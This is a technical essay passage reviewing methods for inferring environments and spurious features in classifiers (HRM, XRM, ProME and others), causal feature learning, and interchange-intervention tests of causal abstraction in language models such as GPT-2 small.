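*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, HRM, that doesn't fix the split in advance. It starts by treating every feature as possibly spurious, then repeats three steps.

1. Cluster the records by how the possibly spurious features relate to the label, so that each cluster has its own relationship.
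2. Treat the clusters as environments, and select features that predict the label well and in the same way in each.
3. Treat the features not selected as possibly spurious, and cluster again.

Removing invariant features from the clustering should make the clusters differ more in their spurious relationships, which should make the invariant features easier to find. Liu and colleagues prove that the right environments lead to the right features. They also prove that, given the right features and data from every environment, at least one optimal split is good enough to rule out the spurious features. These results don't guarantee that the loop will succeed when it starts without the right environments or the right features.

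In one simulation, 95% of the training data came from an environment with one spurious relationship and 5% from an environment where it was reversed. Across ten test environments, HRM had an average error of 0.449 (standard deviation 0.010), compared with 0.510 (0.108) for ordinary training. A single round of HRM gave 0.488 (0.078), so repeating it helped. But in the *ZIN* simulation with a changing spurious relationship, HRM was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

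Liu and colleagues also show that recorded environments can be too coarse. Suppose two albums contain photographs of cats and dogs. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but one photographer took most of the cats in the first album and most of the dogs in the second. Comparing the albums rules out the photographer's signature as an invariant feature, but not the background. Splitting each album by whether the animal is on its usual background rules out both.

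### XRM: errors on held-out records

A fully trained network may make no errors on its training data, and choosing when to stop training earlier usually requires some records with known groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for such records by using two networks.

1. Assign each training record at random to one of the two networks, so that each trains on about half the data.
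2. During training, ask the other network to classify each record. Replace the record's label with that network's answer with probability (p − 1/k) · k/(k − 1), where p is the network's confidence and k is the number of classes. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives a probability of 80%.
3. Repeat with different training settings, and keep the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end.
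4. Put a record in one environment if both networks predict its original label, and in the other if either gets it wrong.

Changing labels in step 2 makes the networks rely more and more on whichever feature is easiest to learn. If that feature is spurious, most of the records they misclassify will be ones where it is misleading.

Pezeshki and colleagues open their paper by reporting that Group DRO with these environments reached 87% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 61% for ordinary training and 87% for Group DRO with human labels. Averaged over ten runs, the gain was smaller, from 70.4% to 86.1%, with 88.0% for human labels. They list EIIL at 78.7% with group labels available for choosing the settings and 64.5% without them, so the main advance was no longer needing those labels.

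XRM has the same limitation as EIIL. Two versions of the coloured digits have identical pooled data. XRM scored 71% on the version where shape was the invariant feature and 57% on the version where colour was. Ordinary training scored 37% and 85%, respectively.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still rely on an assumption about which features a network learns first. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the split into the classifier as a tree. After each round of training, every class divides into an "easy" branch for records the network got right and a "hard" branch for the rest, and the network learns to predict the branch as well as the class. In the version with two branches per class, the hard landbird branch received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy one kept 92.3% of landbirds on land.

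They also calculate how many errors should come from records where the shortcut misleads. If the shortcut matches the label with probability ρ and the network departs from the shortcut with probability ε, the share is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although such records are only 5% of the data. Garg and colleagues note that the method fails if these records are easy to learn.

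*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the data at the median of a margin, which measures how much closer a record is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It then refits the network's last layer on validation data with known groups, which makes the value of the split itself hard to judge. Taking the margins from the network being trained instead of a separate one raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before the refitting, but afterwards accuracy was 90.3% with the network being trained and 90.6% with the separate one.

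The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The results come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Year | Known groups used for | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 2021 | Choosing settings | 78.7% |
| XRM | 2024 | Nothing | 86.1% |
| Tree of easy and hard branches | 2026 | Nothing | 88.0% |
| ProME | 2026 | Choosing settings and fitting the last layer | 93.1% |

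*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that several correction methods generally did worse with groups inferred by an automatic tool, SpRAy, than with the true groups. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the number of environments is also unknown.

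### Why splitting by correctness can describe the label

These methods are meant for training robust classifiers, and a split that serves that purpose can mislead someone who wants to explain an existing classifier. Whether a decision is correct depends on both the label and the decision, so splitting by correctness conditions on their common effect. With two classes, the decision equals the label in the correct group and is its opposite in the incorrect group. Any rule that predicts the label therefore predicts the decision equally well in the correct group, and the reversed rule does so in the incorrect group.

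Take the first process in *ZIN* again, with a classifier that outputs X2 and ignores X1. The table shows the fidelity of three rules.

| Records | Share of the data | "Output X2" | "Output X1" | "Output the opposite of X1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Incorrect decisions | 15% | 100% | 25% | 75% |

The 75% is only how often X1 matches the label. An analyst whose records omit X2 might instead conclude that the classifier follows X1 for some inputs and reverses it for others. Lists of concepts for images often have such gaps. Changing X1 and rerunning the classifier would expose the mistake.

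Nobody can use such a split for a new patient either, because choosing the right rule requires knowing whether the decision is correct. An analyst who knew both the decision and whether it was correct would already know the diagnosis.

The split may also describe a different classifier from the one being explained. EIIL's reference classifier for Waterbirds was only partly trained, and XRM changes labels to make its networks more biased. The ordinary network that Creager and colleagues compared with EIIL classified every training image correctly, so splitting those images by its errors would have left one group empty. To study an existing classifier, an analyst should use that classifier's own errors on records it was not trained on.

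Impure groups are a bigger problem for explanation than for training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that flags about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are images with a misleading background. Giving the flagged images more weight still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, in a single run, because extra weight on ordinary images does little harm. But at least half of the flagged images must have been ordinary, so a rule for that group would describe a mixture. A median split mixes the images even more, because only 5% of the training images have a misleading background. Even if they all fall in the same half, they make up only 10% of it.

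The impossibility theorem in *ZIN* is a smaller obstacle than these problems when explaining a classifier. The theorem concerns the rule that determines the label, which nobody can query, but an analyst who has the classifier can test directly how its inputs affect its output.

### Using errors to find shortcuts

A split by correctness can still suggest which feature a classifier relies on. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no recorded environments. Correctly classified planes tended to be in blue skies and correctly classified deer on green landscapes, while the misclassified ones had less typical backgrounds. This suggests that the networks relied on background colour. Creager and colleagues also suggested using inferred environments to find subgroups on which a model does badly, but left this for later work.

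Garg and colleagues' heatmaps for Waterbirds showed that the easy waterbird branch of their tree responded mainly to the water and the surrounding scene, and the hard branch to the bird's body. The tree chooses a branch from the image alone, so it can split new images without labels. However, each final branch belongs to one class, so every image in it gets the same decision. An analyst looking for decision rules would have to combine the easy branches of all the classes, and likewise the hard ones. The resulting rules would explain the tree, not some other classifier.

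For an existing classifier, it is safer to use the errors only to find a candidate feature:

1. Run the classifier on labelled records from outside its training data.
2. Within each true class, compare the correct decisions with the incorrect ones, and look for a feature that distinguishes them.
3. Set the two groups aside, change that feature in new inputs, and see whether the decision changes.
4. If it does, try splitting on the feature itself, and measure the fidelity of the rules in each part.

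The crude classifier outputs "pneumonia" for every portable X-ray, so at the first hospital it is wrong about pneumonia patients who had a fixed X-ray and about other patients who had a portable one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the machine perfectly separates the correct decisions from the incorrect ones. Changing the machine flips every decision, which confirms that the classifier uses it. Splitting on the machine gives a constant rule in each part, and the two rules together are equivalent to the single rule "output M".

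This search can find only shortcuts that sometimes fail. If the hospital had used the portable machine for all its pneumonia patients and nobody else, the classifier would have made no errors there, and the search would have found nothing, even though the classifier relied entirely on the machine.

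## Can the split follow what the classifier itself computes?

An analyst can ignore where the records came from and group inputs by how the classifier responds to them. Grouping by the final decision alone only restates the decisions. Grouping by the classifier's internal values can reveal more, but it requires a hypothesis about what those values represent.

### Inputs with the same effect

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, group images by their effect on a behaviour T, such as a person's yes-or-no answer. They define two partitions:

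- **Observational partition.** Images i and j belong together if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j), so that T is equally likely when either image occurs naturally.
- **Causal partition.** They belong together if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), where man(I = i) means that someone changes the image to i and leaves everything else alone.

The two can differ when a hidden variable influences both the image and the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is a doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia. Half of all X-rays show a shadow on the lung. Independently of that, half are labelled "portable" because the patient was too ill to walk to the fixed machine. The doctor ignores the label but has seen how ill the patient is. The chance of a diagnosis is 10%, plus 50 percentage points if there is a shadow and 30 if the patient is too ill to walk.

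| X-ray | Chance of a diagnosis when it occurs naturally | Chance when someone substitutes it |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow, no label | 10% | 25% |
| No shadow, label | 40% | 25% |
| Shadow, no label | 60% | 75% |
| Shadow, label | 90% | 75% |

Replacing an X-ray doesn't change how ill the patient is, so each figure in the last column is an average over very ill patients and others. The observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The label predicts the diagnosis, but adding or removing the label doesn't change the diagnosis.

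### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that this holds for almost all distributions that produce a given observational partition. The causal partition is then a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that it may merge observational classes but never splits one.

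"Almost all" means that the exceptions have Lebesgue measure zero, so probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of being an exception. The proof shows that exceptions occur only when the probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation.

There are exceptions. If a shadow and severe illness each added 40 points, X-rays with only a shadow and X-rays with only a label would both lead to a diagnosis 50% of the time. They would form one observational class, even though substituting a shadow-only X-ray leads to a diagnosis 70% of the time and substituting a label-only X-ray does so 30% of the time. A slight change to either 40-point effect would put them in separate classes, but a limited sample might not show the difference. An analyst would need about 10,000 X-rays of each kind to reliably tell a 49% chance from a 51% chance.

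In practice, the theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) recommends learning the observational classes first, running an experiment on at least one input from each, and merging the classes that give the same result. The X-ray example would take four experiments, however many images there are. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) draws on the theorem to argue that a partition learned from observational data can also be used to answer questions about interventions.

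### Testing the classes by altering images

Chalupka and colleagues tried their method on simulated images with horizontal and vertical bars. A horizontal bar made the behaviour more likely, while a vertical bar was correlated with it only through a hidden common cause. They trained a small neural network to predict the causal class, then searched for the smallest change to each image that would switch the network's prediction.

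At first, almost 40% of these changes failed to affect the behaviour as intended. Chalupka and colleagues added the altered images to the training data with their true causal classes, retrained the network and repeated the process. After 20 rounds, about 6% failed. The network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars without changing the vertical ones.

In a second experiment, the behaviour was whether people saw a particular handwritten digit. Ten networks, one per digit, each altered 1,000 images per round, and five people labelled each altered image. The error fell over the rounds as the networks learned to remove the strokes of the old digit and draw those of the new one. The changes also became larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 requires changing more than a few pixels.

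An analyst could use the same loop to test a decision rule. They would find small changes that should flip the decision according to the rule, run the classifier on the altered inputs, and correct the rule wherever the decision stays the same.

### Job training and newspapers

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the theorem to continuous outcomes such as income. It sorts the outcome into bins and treats two inputs as equivalent if each bin has the same probability under both. The classes depend on the choice of bins, because two inputs can have different effects within a single bin.

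One of their applications is to the job-training programme that Teng and Lin also studied. A neural network estimated how people's incomes would change given their age, education and participation, and a clustering algorithm grouped people with similar estimates. With two clusters, one contained mostly younger participants and the other mostly older non-participants. But some young non-participants fell into the same cluster as the young participants, which suggests that training made less difference to young people. A regression supported this by showing a significantly larger gain from training among people of above-average age.

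Huang and colleagues stress that this interpretation requires random assignment to the programme. Otherwise, young people with better prospects might have been less likely to join, which could also make the two groups' incomes look alike. Even a randomised trial doesn't assign people's ages, so with respect to age the clusters are only observational classes and don't show what changing someone's age would do.

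Huang and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to the more liberal *Washington Post*, one to the more conservative *Washington Times*, or no subscription. In the original analysis, the estimated effect of both newspapers was to move readers' views in a liberal direction. When Huang and colleagues replaced the readers' individual characteristics with clusters, the estimated effect of the *Times* was to move views in a conservative direction. I would not read much into this, because the original effects were not statistically significant and the new ones had similar significance levels.

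### When the behaviour is a classifier's decision

Someone who can run a classifier on any input doesn't need the theorem. The input and the decision have no hidden common cause, so P(Ŷ | X = x) = P(Ŷ | man(X = x)) for every input x, and the observational and causal partitions are the same. For a deterministic yes-or-no classifier, this partition has two classes, the inputs that get "yes" and those that get "no".

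Like the split by decision in the three-coin example, this partition explains nothing by itself. It becomes an explanation only when someone describes its classes in meaningful features. For the crude classifier that outputs "pneumonia" for every portable X-ray, "images from the portable machine" is a useful description, but a list of pixel patterns isn't. Neither partition's definition supplies such a description. The classes in the bar experiment were easy to describe because Chalupka and colleagues designed the images that way.

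Using a richer response than the final decision splits the data into more classes. In a 2016 paper, Chalupka and colleagues simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images, without choosing in advance which behaviour to study. A horizontal bar made some of the neurons fire in a single pulse 80% of the time, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire rhythmically 80% of the time. The algorithm correctly sorted the images into four classes: no bars, a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, or both. It also ignored a strong rhythm in the remaining neurons that was unrelated to the images.

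If an analyst treated a classifier's internal values as the response, almost every input would be its own class, because these values usually differ at least slightly between any two inputs. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that causal classes may be barely coarser than the raw data. The analyst therefore has to decide which internal differences matter, for example by starting from a hypothesis about what the classifier computes.

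### Swapping internal values between inputs

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a small causal model describes what happens inside a network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds z. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions:

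1. Run the network on a source input, such as 4 + 5 + 6, and record the values at the location that supposedly holds x + y.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the values at that location with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with that of the causal model after the same swap, which is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match:

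IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with N_{L←s}(b) = C_{V←s}(b)) / (number of pairs tested).

Here N is the network, C the causal model, b the base input and s the source input. L is the location in the network that supposedly holds the variable V. Fidelity compares outputs on ordinary inputs, whereas IIA also tests the steps between input and output.

This can distinguish the two circuits for the three-coin classifier, the one that uses X3 as a switch and the one that computes "X1 = 1 and X3 = 0" and "X2 = 1 and X3 = 1". With (0, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 1) as the source, copying the switch value from the source makes the first circuit output the base's X2, which is 1. In the second circuit, both intermediate values are 0 for both inputs, so copying them leaves the output at 0.

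A variable in a real network is often spread over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example of a trained network whose weights don't show whether it implements a given algorithm. A common way to find such a variable is distributed alignment search, which looks for it in weighted combinations of the neurons' values. The method trains the weights of these combinations, but not the network's own weights, so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output.

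### The largest set of inputs that fits

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the hypothesis might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it might be slightly wrong everywhere. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis never failed.

They studied two networks that, like the text classifiers in *UNMASK*, predict whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". BERT, a pretrained language model, was right on 88% of the test examples, and an LSTM, a simpler network, was right on 46%. The causal model compares the matching words in the two sentences, then the phrases, then the whole sentences.

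For each hypothesis, they took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and tried all one million swaps. They then drew a graph, joining two examples with a line if the swaps in both directions gave the output predicted by the hypothesis. In a clique, every example is joined to every other, so the hypothesis holds for every swap within it.

For almost every step of the causal model, BERT had a clique containing a substantial share of the examples, while the LSTM's cliques were much smaller. One step, the comparison of the sentences' objects, fitted best in BERT's fourth layer. Geiger and colleagues also used probes, small models trained to predict a variable from the network's internal values. The probes found this information at nearly every location, but the swaps showed that the network used it at only a few.

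Geiger and colleagues point out that these conclusions apply only to the examples in each clique. A clique can also be large just because all its examples have the same value of the variable. Swapping that value should then change nothing, so the swaps hardly test the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues required at least one swap in each clique to change the predicted output, which rules out only the most extreme cases.

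### Different causal models for different inputs

The inputs left out of a clique may fit another causal model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) assign different inputs to different causal models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and it got all 1,000 combinations right.

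Each candidate model has one internal variable, which holds X, Y, Z, X + Y, Y + Z, X + Z or X + Y + Z. The last is the trivial model, because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the answer. Up to layer 4, the models whose variable holds a single number fitted well, so the network had not yet added any numbers together. By layer 11, only the trivial model fitted.

Every other model fitted only partly. Among the models with a sum of two numbers, X + Y fitted best. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z while processing Y.

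They divide the inputs among the candidates with a greedy algorithm:

1. For each non-trivial candidate and each pair of inputs, try the swap in both directions. Score the pair 1 if both swaps give the predicted output, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. For each candidate, rank the unassigned inputs by their total score with the others.
3. Go down the ranking, adding an input to the candidate's set only if the average score within the set stays at or above a threshold λ.
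4. Assign the largest of these sets to its candidate, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining inputs.
5. When no candidate can take any more inputs, assign the rest to the trivial model.

Faithfulness is the IIA, and strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. With a higher λ, the explanation is more faithful but usually covers fewer inputs. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength.

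The three-coin classifier shows how this can find a split. Suppose a network stores either X1 or X2, depending on X3, and outputs the stored value. Under the first candidate, the stored value is X1, and the network uses it when X3 = 0 and otherwise uses X2 directly. Under the second, the stored value is X2, and the network uses it when X3 = 1 and otherwise uses X1 directly. Over all pairs of the eight inputs, each candidate has an IIA of only 57%.

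With λ = 1, the first candidate's four highest-ranked inputs are those with X3 = 0. Every swap among them gives the predicted output, and adding any other input would cause a failure. The second candidate takes the four inputs with X3 = 1. The combination has perfect faithfulness and a strength of 100%, and the algorithm has split the inputs on X3 without anyone suggesting it. In this simple case, the stored value is the decision itself, so fitting rules to the decisions in each region would give the same split.

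### Results on arithmetic and logic

For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues applied the algorithm to layer 7. At faithfulness thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combinations of candidates covered more inputs than any single candidate, and the combination of all candidates covered the most. At a threshold of 0.8, combinations no longer had an advantage. The network therefore seems to have computed more of the sum for some inputs than for others by layer 7.

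In the second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". The network could evaluate the part in brackets and then apply the outer "not", or it could first use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside the brackets. There were 64 possible inputs, and the analysis used layer 10.

At perfect faithfulness, a single candidate that tracked X, or the operator in front of it, covered at most 50% of the inputs. Combining such a candidate with one that tracked the result of applying that operator to X raised coverage to 75%. The best combination covered 88%. It paired a candidate that tracked the operator in front of X with one that tracked an intermediate value from the De Morgan method, and each alone covered less than half of the inputs.

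At a threshold of 0.8, every candidate covered all 64 inputs. This is weak evidence for any of them, because two unrelated true-or-false outputs can agree half the time by chance. Meeting the same threshold is stronger evidence in the addition task, where the answers range from 3 to 30.

### Testing the parts on new inputs

Pîslar and colleagues chose the parts and measured their faithfulness on the same inputs. Their tasks were so small that these were all the possible inputs, but in a larger task some of the measured faithfulness could be due to chance. For example, if the swaps between each pair of 1,000 inputs independently had a 50% chance of agreeing with a hypothesis, the largest set in which every pair agreed would still contain about 15 inputs.

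Their algorithm also lists the inputs in each part without describing them, so it can't assign a new input to a part. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a way to do this in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They find a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs fit the hypothesis, then train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether the input belongs to the set. They can then test the hypothesis on new inputs that this classifier places in the set.

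In one test, GPT-2 small computed "(A and B) or C". The hypothesis that a certain location held the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs that fitted this hypothesis were mostly those where A and B were not both true, so the answer was the same as C. The location therefore apparently held C rather than the answer. If A, B and C are independent fair coins, a location that holds only C would give a similar IIA of 81%.

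The split therefore revealed a missing variable, "A and B". When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for that variable, they found an earlier location that distinguished A from B. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

They also studied Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs fitted this hypothesis, and the inputs that fitted best mostly asked about statements near the beginning or end of the list.

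| How new inputs were selected | Pairs that fit | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about one of the first three statements or the last | 81% | 90% |
| Internal features from a sparse autoencoder | 97% | 98% |

The sparse autoencoder gave the better fit, but the rule based on position is much easier to read, and anyone can apply it without examining the model. For a readable explanation, I would accept the lower IIA.

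In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA was only 14.3%, but the method found two sets with an IIA of about 98%, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. This good fit shows very little, because swapping the language between cities that share it should change nothing. The researchers treat the result as a failure of the hypothesis, since swaps between languages rarely worked.

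In the logic task, the answer is always "true" when A and B are both true, so swaps among those inputs don't test the hypothesis either. A better measure would count only the swaps that should change the output.

Li and colleagues also restrict the analysis to inputs that the network classifies correctly, to distinguish a wrong hypothesis from a wrong answer by the network. This does little harm in these two tasks, where accuracy was above 98%. But the restriction would leave out a classifier's mistakes, which are often what most needs explaining. An analyst can include these mistakes by using candidate models that predict the classifier's decision instead of the label.

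### Fits that come too easily

The greedy algorithm can only choose among the candidate models someone supplies. If none resembles what the network does, the algorithm may assign most inputs to the trivial model or, if the threshold is low, to a wrong candidate. Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured search within a given task, and they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses.

A high IIA is also informative only if there are limits on how the network's values are translated into the model's variables, for example allowing only a small number of weighted sums. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that if any translation is allowed, every network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. Roughly, the network must solve the task, be large enough to contain the algorithm, and lose almost no information between layers.

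Even with such a restriction, swaps are a limited test. The strict definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) requires every possible intervention on the causal model to have a counterpart in the network. Swaps, also called interchange interventions, use only internal values that some actual input produces, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) classes a match on swaps alone as a weaker kind of abstraction. This weaker kind may be enough for explaining decisions on ordinary inputs. But a match can also arise through spurious pathways in the network, which *Parasite Features* (2026) examines.

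Splitting the inputs makes a good fit even easier to get, because the analyst chooses which inputs each causal model should account for, as well as the translation and the models themselves. A fair test would fix all three choices first, then try swaps between inputs that the analyst didn't use to make them.
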